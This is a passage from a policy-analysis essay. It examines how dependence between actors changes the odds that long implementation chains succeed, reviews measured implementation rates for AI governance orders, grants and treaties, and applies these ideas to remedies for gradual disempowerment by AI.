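The upper limit applies when refusals overlap as much as possible, and the lower limit when they overlap as little as possible. Both limits are attainable, so narrowing the range requires more information.

If seventy actors each have a 0.95 chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Each actor refuses in 5 percent of cases, so twenty actors whose refusals never overlapped would block every case. For n actors, the lower limit rises above zero only if their average chance of agreeing exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.986 for seventy. The multiplicative model gives 0.028, near the bottom of the range.

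If two actors tend to agree or refuse in the same cases, their decisions are positively dependent. The chance that both agree is then p₁ × p₂ plus the covariance, a positive amount that measures how much their decisions vary together. Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this result to longer chains and conclude that, under positive dependence, multiplying the individual probabilities understates the chance that every link succeeds.

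A hypothetical example shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose the political climate is favourable 80 percent of the time, and each actor then has a 0.99 chance of agreeing. The rest of the time it is hostile, and each actor's chance falls to 0.79. Each actor's average chance of agreeing is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79, or 0.95.

In a favourable climate, all seventy actors agree with probability 0.495. In a hostile one, the chance is about 1 in 15 million. The climate is favourable with probability 0.8, so the programme succeeds about 40 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.495 = 0.396). Someone who knew only the average probability of agreement and raised it to the seventieth power would have expected 3 percent.

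An experienced official could work with two of these actors for years without noticing the dependence behind this difference. Any two of them both agree 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 90.25 percent if they decided independently, and the correlation between their decisions is only 0.13.

The 40 percent figure depends on the illustrative numbers chosen. If the climate were favourable only half the time, with chances of 0.99 then and 0.91 otherwise, the average would still be 0.95, but the programme would succeed 25 percent of the time. Both results are far above 3 percent because most of the refusals fall in periods when the programme would have failed anyway.

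A shared climate has the opposite effect on persistence, making a repeated request less likely to succeed. In the first example, an actor who refuses is probably refusing because times are bad, and times may still be bad when supporters ask again. The chance that one actor refuses twice in the same climate is 0.0089, more than three times the 0.0025 it would be if the two refusals were independent.

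| How the seventy actors decide (average chance 0.95) | One request each | Up to two requests each |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.028 | 0.84 |
| In a shared climate | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The shared climate makes success about fourteen times as likely as it would be if the actors decided independently when each is asked once, but slightly less likely when each is asked twice. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the general result that if a main route and its backup tend to fail together, multiplying their separate chances of failure makes the pair look safer than it is. This applies to alternative routes through a policy chain as well as to second requests.

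In their main experiment, which covered 18,000 tasks, one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but getting that model from a different company made no significant further difference. If legally separate agencies use the same AI model to review applications, their mistakes may coincide too.

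The climate example suggests that a programme's success depends partly on when its supporters try. With two requests per actor, a programme has a 99 percent chance of success in the favourable climate and only 4 percent in the hostile one. Supporters may not know which climate they are in, but the first answers help them tell. If the first actor refuses, the chance that the climate is hostile rises from 20 to 84 percent, and it may be better to wait for an election than to ask again next week. If ten actors in a row agree, that chance falls below 3 percent, and supporters should probably move quickly before the climate changes. Waiting is less attractive when the remedy has a deadline, as remedies for structural AI risk may.

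Better records would help narrow the range. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives an example of three links that each succeed 60 percent of the time. From this alone, the chance that all three succeed could be anything from 0 to 60 percent. If each pair is also known to succeed together 46.5 percent of the time, the range shrinks to between 33 and 46.5 percent. Multiplying the three chances as if they were independent gives 21.6 percent, well below that range. A researcher could collect similar figures for agencies that have reviewed the same programmes, though seventy actors make 2,415 pairs, and few pairs will have met often enough to give a reliable figure.

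Fitting a standard model of dependence to the records is risky. In the three-link example, one common model gives a 0.392 chance that all three links succeed, but another pattern of dependence fits exactly the same figures for single links and pairs and gives 0.330. If the model is wrong in this way, collecting more of the same data won't correct the error and will make the researcher more confident in it.

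### Alexander's objections

Bowen had repaired the model's assumptions, but Ernest Alexander, an urban planning scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, questioned whether the original model had ever been a sound account of implementation. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) tested how sensitive the model's result was and concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and computations. He also concluded that the probabilities have no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of implementation.

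With seventy clearances, every percentage point added to p between 0.95 and 0.99 roughly doubles the programme's chance of success, from 0.028 at 0.95 to 0.057 at 0.96, 0.12 at 0.97, 0.24 at 0.98 and 0.49 at 0.99. An analyst who misjudged p by two points would therefore misjudge the chance of success by a factor of about four. The paradox can disappear without any of Bowen's amendments if actors who look 95 percent willing are really 99.5 percent willing, because the programme would then succeed 70 percent of the time.

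Evidence would not easily settle the matter either. An agency that has granted its last hundred comparable requests could still have a true refusal rate as high as 3 percent, because an agency with that rate would grant a hundred in a row about one time in twenty. A chain of seventy such agencies might therefore have anything from a 12 percent chance of success to near certainty. Few agencies have considered a hundred comparable requests, and the programmes that people most want to forecast tend to be new.

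The most damaging of the three objections is probably that the model is a special case. Some programmes nearly meet the formula's conditions, such as a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, although a parliament that rejects it can vote again. Medicare was not like this, and neither are most programmes that pay benefits or fund local services, because they can carry on after losing some participants.

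Alexander also suggested that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another, whereas Bowen saw dependence as something a clever manager could exploit. Organisations that expect to need each other in future have a reason to compromise, and each has some idea of what the other can accept. EDA was a new agency in 1966 and was dealing with World Airways over a single hangar, so neither had much to lose by being difficult with the other. This fits Alexander's suggestion, although one case cannot confirm it.

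Later research has paid more attention to what comes between a government's intentions and its performance. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, returned to Pressman and Wildavsky's argument and reviewed what scholars knew about these intervening variables. Counting clearances is only a beginning for this work, because the same number can produce very different results depending on who holds the clearances and how they are connected.

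Some of the original argument still holds. Adding another necessary clearance cannot raise the chance of success if everyone else behaves as before, however their decisions depend on one another. It can help if the new actor's approval makes others more willing to agree, as an independent auditor's might. Pressman and Wildavsky were also right that general goodwill does not guarantee a result, since a programme can fail every time even if each of its seventy actors agrees 95 percent of the time.

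A programme that needs seventy clearances can still have a 95 percent chance of success, so the number of clearances does not prove that it will fail. A supporter who expects a bill to be carried out because everybody likes it and a sceptic who writes it off because seventy people must sign are both guessing how those people's decisions are connected. They cannot work out from the formula whether the odds are 3 percent or 40 percent. They would need to know how often comparable programmes have succeeded.

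## Measured success rates and common errors in estimating them

Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of AI policies from proposal onward and counted how many changed conduct. Researchers have instead measured single steps or a few consecutive steps, such as whether agencies carried out an order or whether cities kept a practice they had tested. The success rates range from about 2 percent to about 90 percent, and much of that variation comes from how success was defined in each study.

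### Orders to federal agencies

The most careful count for AI policy covers requirements that the US government set for its own agencies. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) broke two presidential orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met each one. They confirmed that agencies had carried out 12 (27 percent) and missed 7 (16 percent), but could not determine whether agencies had met the other 26. Their text gives 11 as the number carried out, but their percentages and the other two counts imply 12.

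The summary figure of fewer than 40 percent verified is easy to misread as more than 60 percent not done. The assessment used only public material, and many of the requirements did not oblige agencies to publish anything. For example, an agency could join a committee on trustworthy AI, as the 2020 order expected, without announcing it. If agencies had met all 26 of the unsettled requirements, the success rate would be 84 percent. If they had met none, it would be 27 percent. Counting only the 19 settled cases gives 63 percent, but cases with public evidence may not be typical.

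The measured success rate depends as much on which agencies are counted as on the standard of proof. The 2020 order told agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. Of the 220 agencies it might have covered, 52 (24 percent) had done so. But an agency that uses no AI has nothing to list, and the order did not make clear whether such an agency had to say so. Among the 49 agencies already known to use AI, 26 (53 percent) had published an inventory.

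Some of these successes were weak. The Department of Energy published the plan for regulating AI that the 2019 order required, but wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Homeland Security published an inventory that left out the facial recognition system its border agency uses on travellers, even though the agency had a public website about it. A yes-or-no count records both as compliance and doesn't show how much the requirements were diluted.

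Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and say vague wording made the problem worse. They also acknowledge that agencies may not have expected the 2020 order to last, because the president who signed it had just lost an election. They had few comparable studies from outside AI, so it is hard to know whether AI orders fare worse than other orders.

The odds of success at a link can also change within a few years. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up using public data up to October 2024, reports a publication rate of 12 percent for the plans due under the 2019 order and 86 percent for a later group of agencies. Some of the rise may come from differences between the groups. Publicity may also have helped, since at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after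 Lawrence and colleagues released their first results in December 2022.

A third presidential order, from 2023, contained 150 requirements. After about 90 days, the White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 first-stage requirements, and Stanford HAI could verify that 19 (90 percent) were complete or well advanced. That rate covers only the earliest tasks, and President Trump rescinded the whole order in early 2025. His administration released its own AI Action Plan that July, with 103 recommendations. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, a majority had seen progress a year later, which is a much easier test to pass than completion, and delivery was still under way in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports.

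### Guardrails that nobody had to add

The lowest figure, about 2 percent, comes from federal grants. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunities that non-defence agencies posted between 2009 and 2024. They searched the notices for AI terms, read the 633 matches by hand, and kept 407 that funded AI or encouraged grant winners to use it. Only nine of the 407 set criteria or restrictions specific to AI.

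Agencies had no such rule to follow, so the 98 percent figure does not measure disobedience. When the White House budget office set safeguards for agencies' own use of AI in 2024, it exempted grants. The nine cases therefore show how often officials used a power they did not have to use. The search would also have missed a general privacy condition that applied to AI without mentioning it.

Bateyko and Levy describe what can happen when officials have the power to set conditions on a grant but don't use it. The federal housing department gave local officials money for security cameras to reduce crime, and some of them used the cameras' facial recognition to watch tenants. When members of Congress complained, the department replied that nobody had broken the terms of the grant. It banned automated surveillance in later grants. The estimated odds for a remedy for structural AI risk that merely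 permits officials to set conditions should probably start nearer to 2 percent than to 50, at least until a scandal gives them a reason to act.

### From a rule on paper to a changed decision

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) cite both the 45 requirements and the nine grants, but their own research is about what people can do when a government's AI affects them. They analysed 49 documents from 19 US states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI Leadership Council. In North Carolina, all 25 recommendations in the July 2026 roadmap have an owner and a completion date, and orders for AI inventories and oversight teams are already in force. Agencies must notify people whom their AI may affect, but the document that creates this duty also states that no one can enforce it. Gaikwad and colleagues found nothing in force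 that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI.

Someone who is refused a benefit can still use the ordinary appeal, but without notice they may not know that AI was involved. The governor can order agencies to make inventories, but only the legislature can create an enforceable right. Two bills with enforcement provisions have not advanced there since 2025. As one council member put it, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". These findings don't establish a failure rate, because the researchers stopped observing on 8 September 2026, before most of the roadmap's dates had arrived, and had only one report from each of the other 18 states.

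An experiment with a voluntary framework gives similar evidence, but language models played all the staff. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in an imaginary lending company. GPT-5.5 played a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of an AI system. In each role, it had to use the framework to deal with one of three problems involving either a conventional risk-scoring model or a chatbot-like assistant for loan officers. It gave five answers for each of the 24 combinations of role, problem and system, and a language model scored all 120.

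Every answer got full marks for understanding the job, turning the framework into tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Only 57 of the 120 got full marks for governance value, which required the work to reach someone with the authority to act on it, and only 22 described a convincing way to reduce risk. All 30 of the senior executives' answers had governance value, compared with six of the middle managers' and three of the system owners'. The risk-scoring model was easier to govern than the assistant, with 17 convincing answers out of 60 compared with five. When the problem was that loan officers had come to rely on the assistant too much, none of the 20 answers succeeded. Of the three cases, this is the closest to structural AI risk, because the assistant could work as designed and still change how people make decisions.

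Simons and Broniatowski point out that their simulated staff knew unusually well who held which powers, so real companies might do worse. They might also do better, because a real middle manager can talk to colleagues in person, ask again next month or find an ally, while the model could give only one written answer. The scoring also rewarded access to authority, so people without much of it were always likely to score badly. There were no real loans to check, so "risk reduction" meant that a language model found the answer convincing. The 18 percent is therefore not an estimate for real companies, but the idea that paperwork is the easy part is worth testing with human staff.

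Some support for this comes from British local government. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff about AI in public services. National guidance from 2024 told civil servants never to put personal data into public AI tools, but interviewees reported that council staff were secretly pasting confidential case notes into them. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is.

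### From evidence to policy

Many proposals for AI assume that governments will adopt a measure once a trial shows that it works. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, checked this in 30 US cities. Between 2015 and 2019, the cities had run 73 randomised trials with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government letters and emails, for example to get more people to pay bills on time. From 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it was using the new version. Departments were using it in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent.

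The trial results made little difference to which messages cities adopted, even though adoption should have been easy. The changes were cheap, the evidence was local, and the cities had dealt with any political objections before the trial began. Cities adopted 30 percent of the messages that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those that had apparently made things worse. Adoption was more common after large effects than after small ones, 38 percent against 17 percent, but in a sample this size the difference could be chance.

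The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent a letter or email of that kind. Cities that did adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 trials. When the trial had created a new message, the city kept sending it in only 6 of 52 trials and sent nothing in the rest. The gap was just as large for emails, which cost almost nothing, and it persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Whether a message already existed was not randomized, so a hidden difference between the projects may explain some of the gap. The researchers attribute it to inertia, because someone has to find the time and staff to start a new routine, whereas an existing one continues without that effort.

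The other adoption rates that DellaVigna and colleagues collected range from zero to 54 percent. None of the ten sites of a US car rental firm adopted a new pricing method, and 14 percent of 132 football makers in Pakistan adopted a more efficient production method. Of 41 development projects that USAID funded, 24 percent reached more than a million people. Of 633 policies that China tested in some regions, 54 percent went national.

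*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether showing research to mayors changes policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, the researchers invited a random 881 out of 1,818 to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether the municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

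Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended the session. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, the 881 invitations led about 33 more municipalities to send reminders, or one for every 26 invitations. The session may also have worked by drawing attention to unpaid tax or by telling mayors that such letters existed, and a plain recommendation might have done as well. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money for the mayor who sends them. A rule that slows the replacement of staff by AI would cost somebody money, so evidence alone would probably persuade fewer governments to adopt it.

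### From treaties to effects

A treaty may achieve little even after states have agreed to it and it has entered into force. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the largest review of the evidence in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and only those on trade and finance had consistently succeeded. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed likely to improve treaties in other areas.

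This finding is about average effects, so it does not give the percentage of treaties that fail. Researchers have evaluated only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. An average effect near zero also has several possible causes. States may not have done what they promised, or they may have promised only what they were already doing. There may also have been a theory failure, in which everyone carries out every step but the intended effect does not follow. A treaty to limit profitable uses of AI would probably have more in common with environmental treaties than with trade agreements, because each state could gain by letting the others bear the cost.

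### Overrating long conjunctions

Few rates have been measured, so anyone who wants the odds for a whole chain has to estimate some of them, and people make predictable mistakes. Maya Bar-Hillel studied one of these mistakes in a 1973 experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous the following year. People could bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the single draw.

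People made the reverse mistake when one success was enough. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red is 0.52, but most people preferred the even bet. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 percent or 10 percent, and do not adjust far enough from it. They expected the same error to make planners too optimistic about projects in which many things have to go right.

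A minister who needs seven agencies to agree, and hears that each is 90 percent likely to do so, faces the same bet as the seven draws and may well overrate the chance of success. The reverse mistake, underrating the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, would lead people to undervalue having several alternative routes. The experiment does not show how large these errors are, because the bets were nearly equal and a wrong choice shows only which bet looked better.

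In a rare comparison of forecasts with real results in government, DellaVigna and colleagues asked academics and members of nudge units to predict how often the cities would adopt the tested messages. The average forecast was 32 percent, close to the actual 27 percent. But the forecasters expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, and the real gap was 55 points. If this pattern is common, experts' estimates of the success rate for a whole class of programmes deserve more trust than their predictions of which ones will succeed.

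### The multiple-stage fallacy

The opposite mistake is to list many stages, give each a cautious probability and multiply them until the outcome looks impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each, which multiplies to roughly 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the next year.

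Yudkowsky saw three faults in such calculations. Forecasters forget to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded. A candidate who has survived months of hostile scrutiny and won early primaries is stronger than the experts thought, so an even chance at the next stage is too low. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, his overall chance would have been 13 percent. Forecasters are also reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and they leave out ways of reaching the outcome without passing through the listed stages.

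The people in Bar-Hillel's experiment knew the odds of each draw but estimated the combined odds by intuition. Someone who commits the multiple-stage fallacy multiplies correctly, but the odds for each stage are guesses. The same person could make both mistakes about a long plan, first by trusting an intuition about its overall chance of success, then by distrusting that intuition and multiplying guessed odds instead.

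Pressman and Wildavsky's table can be criticized for giving all seventy clearances the same odds regardless of what has happened before, and Alexander objected that those odds had no empirical basis. It would be easy to make a worse error with the measured rates in AI policy, which don't describe steps in the same chain. Multiplying the 27 percent of federal requirements that Lawrence and colleagues confirmed by the 2.2 percent of grants with guardrails and the 18 percent of simulated answers that reduced risk would put the chance that AI governance works at about 1 in 900. The rates also measure different things than this calculation assumes, since the 27 percent is a minimum, the 2.2 percent concerns conditions that nobody had to set, and the 18 percent comes from scores given by a language model.

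One good reply to Yudkowsky is that a single surprising result does not prove a 2 percent forecast wrong, since events with those odds should happen once in fifty times. Silver later admitted that the figure was an educated guess rather than the output of a statistical model, which is a better reason to doubt it. Another good reply is that multiplying the odds is valid for any number of stages, provided that each stage's odds are conditional on success in the earlier ones. A critic therefore has to show which stage's odds are too low or which route to success is missing. Otherwise, people could use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" to dismiss any low estimate for a long plan, even when the plan really is hopeless.

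A list of stages can also be too short. In early 1966, EDA officials would probably not have listed a freeze on federal grants or an argument about debris in the landfill as stages of the Oakland project. Omitting a stage makes the estimated chance of success too high, while omitting a route makes it too low, and there is no general reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Estimating the odds of a new chain

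A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the odds in more than one way and investigating any disagreement between the estimates. If a country is considering a law that would make large employers publish how many jobs they have handed over to AI, the forecaster should first define success as a specific outcome with a deadline, such as usable figures from most large employers within five years, rather than as "progress".

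The next step, before listing any stages, is to look for a base rate for the whole programme. Suppose 4 out of 20 earlier proposals for compulsory disclosure led to usable figures within five years. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent, but it rules out both near certainty and one in a thousand. The base rate should also start from the stage the proposal has reached. The rates for federal AI requirements apply to orders that a president or Congress had already approved, so they are too high for a bill that still has to pass.

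The forecaster should only then list the links and estimate each one's odds of success, assuming all the earlier ones succeeded. The figures below are made up, but they show how much this can matter.

| Link | Odds guessed separately | Odds if all earlier links succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes the law | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The regulator issues a workable rule | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Most large employers file figures | 0.60 | 0.80 |
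| The figures are complete enough to use | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The separate guess for the regulator is lower because it includes futures in which the law never passed and there was no rule to write. The NIST test has the same pattern. Of the 120 answers, 57 had governance value and 22 reduced risk. Multiplying those two rates suggests that 9 percent did both, but all 22 answers that reduced risk also had governance value, so the true figure is 18 percent. The correct calculation multiplies the first rate by 22 out of 57, the share of answers with governance value that also reduced risk.

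The estimate should also include routes to success that the list of links leaves out. Investors might demand the same figures, or a regulator might find that it could already require them under an older law. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a route works when the main one fails, the overall estimate rises from 16 to 25 percent. The 10 percent must be conditional on the main route failing, because a common cause such as a recession could hurt both the bill and the alternatives.

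In this example the answer is close to the base rate of 20 percent, so the forecaster has little more to do. If the list had given 2 percent, the forecaster would need to find either a specific reason why this law is harder than the earlier ones or a link whose probability was set too low. The forecaster can check a link by dividing it into smaller steps. If the regulator's task consists of five steps, each needs a probability of about 0.97 to give 0.85 for the link. If 0.97 seems too high for real steps, 0.85 may be too generous. Someone who has run a similar programme should also read the list, because they are the most likely to notice a missing clearance.

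Forecasters should write down their odds and compare them with what happens, because a modest error repeated at every step becomes a large one over a long chain.

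## From a diagnosis of structural AI risk to changed conduct

We can estimate a chain's odds of success only if we can list its links, and few remedies for structural AI risk are specific enough for that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is an influential diagnosis of the problem, but it also states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### The diagnosis and its remedies

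Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because firms and states need people's work, spending and taxes. AI could end that need. If it did, deliberate pressure would weaken too, because a strike does little harm to a company that can run without its staff.

The trouble in one institution then spreads to others. A company that grows rich by automating can pay for lobbying and advertising, which lead to friendlier laws and public opinion and so help it automate further. No AI system needs to disobey anyone for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues think it could leave people permanently unable to influence the economy or the state, and even lead to human extinction.

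They propose four kinds of remedy. One is measurement, such as tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Another is to limit AI's influence through compulsory human oversight, taxes, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. A third is to strengthen people's influence, such as through faster democratic processes or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The last is basic research into how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving people, since it might gradually stop doing so even if every AI system followed its instructions.

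A legislature could vote on the limits and perhaps on some of the measurement. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it, and a country with strict limits may fall behind one without them.

Later work has produced more research questions than draft laws. In May 2025 one of the paper's authors listed projects that included indicators of disempowerment, studies of earlier shifts in power, simulations with hundreds of AI agents, and AI tools that complement people's work. The author expected red tape to fail in the long run but thought it crucial in the short run, if someone could work out which barriers would be useful and feasible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the narrower field of military AI, where researchers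 still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and people may give up their authority before anyone detects the change.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that the usual remedy, managing governments' attention better, does not address why they often neglect slow, serious problems in favour of minor ones that cause outrage. In Sahoo's account, institutions regard human judgement as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to challenge those decisions, and the loss becomes permanent. This chain could also break, for example if an institution kept enough trained staff to go on checking the AI's work.

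### Thirteen activities between research and results

A remedy that relies on law has to get from research to the people who build or use AI. People who work in AI policy have divided this route into thirteen activities.

| Activity | Who acts | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy research | Academic centres, think tanks, funders | Priorities for the field |
| 2. Applied research | Think tanks, universities, research teams in government and AI companies | Findings on a specific problem |
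| 3. Policy development | Think tanks, agencies, companies' policy teams | A proposal for one jurisdiction |
| 4. Advocacy and lobbying | Campaigners, companies, lobbying firms | A request to a particular decision-maker |
| 5. Lawmaking | Legislators and their staff, ministries | A law with new duties |
| 6. Regulations and guidance | Ministries and regulators | Detailed requirements |
| 7. Standard-setting | Standards bodies, industry experts | Technical specifications and tests |
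| 8. Corporate compliance | Compliance teams, law firms | Internal rules and training |
| 9. Corporate governance | Boards and senior executives | Decisions on products, budgets and markets |
| 10. Quality assurance | Test engineers, product teams | New tests and documents |
| 11. Management of AI development | Team leaders, product managers | Changes in developers' work, and records of them |
| 12. Enforcement and verification | Regulators, auditors, courts | Findings, orders and fines |
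| 13. Policy evaluation | Government evaluators, academics, research firms | Evidence for keeping or changing the policy |

The steps follow a looser order than the table shows. Strategy research only occasionally guides applied research, many laws never get a technical standard, and some governments evaluate none of their policies. When there is an evaluation, its results go back to the people who develop new proposals.

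### A tax on AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other limits, "progressive taxation of AI-generated revenues". The money would go partly to redistribution and partly "to subsidize human participation in key sectors". The suggestion is one line long and doesn't specify a tax rate or define AI-generated revenue, so a government that wanted to adopt it would have to begin with policy development.

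Suppose a think tank drafts the tax for one country. It has to decide whether the interest on a loan counts as AI revenue if a bank's AI approved the loan. Taxing only companies that sell AI would miss the bank, but a tax on every company that uses AI would soon cover nearly all companies. The think tank settles on a tax that rises with a company's revenue per employee. That is easy to measure, but the tax would also hit oil companies, which had high revenue per employee long before AI.

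Campaigners take the draft to the finance ministry, whose officials are also meeting lobbyists for AI companies. The legislature passes the tax, and the tax authority writes rules on how to count contractors and staff abroad. A standards body might specify how companies should record the work that AI does. Companies' tax departments file returns, while their boards decide whether to pay, hire more people or move revenue to a foreign subsidiary. Inspectors check the returns. Some years later, evaluators ask whether more people are working in the sectors the government wanted to support.

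Two of the thirteen links, quality assurance and the management of AI development, have almost no part in the tax, because the list describes rules about how companies build AI. A rule that required human oversight of loan decisions might need both. The tax also needs two links that are not on the list. The legislature has to vote to spend the money on subsidies, and employers have to take the subsidies and give people real work.

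Of the thirteen activities, the tax strictly needs only five: a workable proposal, a law, tax rules, compliance and enforcement. Research and advocacy make the law more likely, but no particular researcher or campaigner has to agree, and others can take over from one who gives up. The tax authority can work without a technical standard, and evaluation comes too late to affect the first few years. Boards cannot refuse the tax, but they can dilute it by rearranging their companies to owe less.

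These links depend heavily on one another. If the law defines "employee" loosely, the tax rules become harder to write, companies can more easily exaggerate their staff numbers, and inspectors lose more cases in court. The subsidies depend on how much the tax raises. Lobbying by AI companies could be a common cause of failure, because it could weaken the law, the rules and the tax authority's budget together.

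### The odds for thirteen links

If all thirteen activities were necessary and independent, and each had a 0.9 chance of going well, the chain would succeed with probability 0.9¹³, or 0.25. If each had a 0.8 chance, that probability would fall to 0.055. The table below adds a second attempt at each link and a shared political climate that is favourable 80 percent of the time. In the 0.8 row, each link has a 0.90 chance in a favourable climate and 0.40 in a hostile one. In the 0.9 row, the chances are 0.95 and 0.70. All these numbers are illustrative.

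| Average chance at each link | Independent, one attempt | Shared climate, one attempt | Independent, up to two attempts | Shared climate, up to two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.055 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

In both rows, a second attempt helps much more than a shared climate, provided that one refusal does not make the next more likely. The climate figures are also generous, because they depend on one climate lasting from the first research paper to the last inspection, which could take a decade and several elections. If the climate changed between links, the odds would move back towards those for independent links.

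Which links the calculation includes matters just as much. If each link has a 0.9 chance of success, a chain of only the five links that the tax strictly needs has a 0.59 chance. Adding the vote on spending and the employers' response lowers that to 0.48.

The diagnosis also suggests that the odds of agreement may worsen from one actor to the next. If AI companies grow richer and more influential while the remedy is moving through the chain, later actors will come under more pressure to refuse. Suppose the first of thirteen actors has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and this chance grows by a tenth of its value at each step, reaching 16 percent for the last actor. The chain then has a 27 percent chance of success, compared with 51 percent if every actor's chance of refusing were 5 percent.

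*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a related worry about the starting point. The original argument assumes institutions still serve people well enough to notice and correct their mistakes. A society whose public debate has already deteriorated might not recognise the problem or be able to coordinate a response. Every link in the chain would then share the same weakness, so asking again would not help much.

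### Researchers and advocates

Many people in AI governance work on the first few links of the chain. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort would do more good in advocacy than in research, and cites a ratio of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in the United States.

The ratio matches a 2025 count by the head of a small lobbying group in Washington, who sorted people by the job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. Managers and support staff could count partly as each. The totals, in full-time jobs, were 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates.

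The lobbyist had a stake in the answer, because most AI safety funders had turned the group down. The list of names is not public. The count left out the group's own staff of ten, and if all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1. If instead every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the efficiency of a full-time advocate, the original ratio would fall to 2.8. The count also left out researchers in Britain, whose work is often relevant to American policy, and including them would raise the ratio. Researchers outnumber advocates under all of these assumptions.

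The argument for changing this is that some kinds of work are much further from a decision than others. Governments can directly change what AI companies have reason to do, while general theory about AI risk is four steps away from government decisions. A theoretical paper has to influence people who comment on proposals or suggest new ones, who have to influence people who draft bills, who have to supply campaigners, who have to persuade legislators. The lobbyist concluded that most such papers have very little effect on policy.

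The value of a piece of research also depends on how many people can use it. Research that makes every advocate 1 percent more effective is worth ten extra advocates in a field of 1,000, but only about half an advocate in a field of 55.75.

The lobbyist suggested that the value of the work is roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy. If each is proportional to the number of people working on it, the product is greatest when the two groups are the same size. Reaching that point would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, which would raise the product by 48 percent. The lobbyist wanted more advocates than researchers. That makes sense only if extra research loses its value faster than extra advocacy does. This may be true when good proposals are already waiting for a sponsor, and the lobbyist knew of eleven that nobody was promoting.

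The best reply is that advocates need a detailed policy to advocate. A legislator who likes the idea of licensing AI will soon ask who needs a licence, which agency issues it and what happens to a company without one. *Position* (2024), a paper that calls for more technical research to support AI governance, warns that poorly designed rules on registration, disclosure or approval could fail to make AI safe and could also favour large companies over small ones. Successful advocacy for such a rule might do more harm than not advocating at all.

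Some of what legislators need is much more basic, though, and requires no further research. The lobbyist met congressional staff who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and one staffer who wanted material to help explain what a data centre is.

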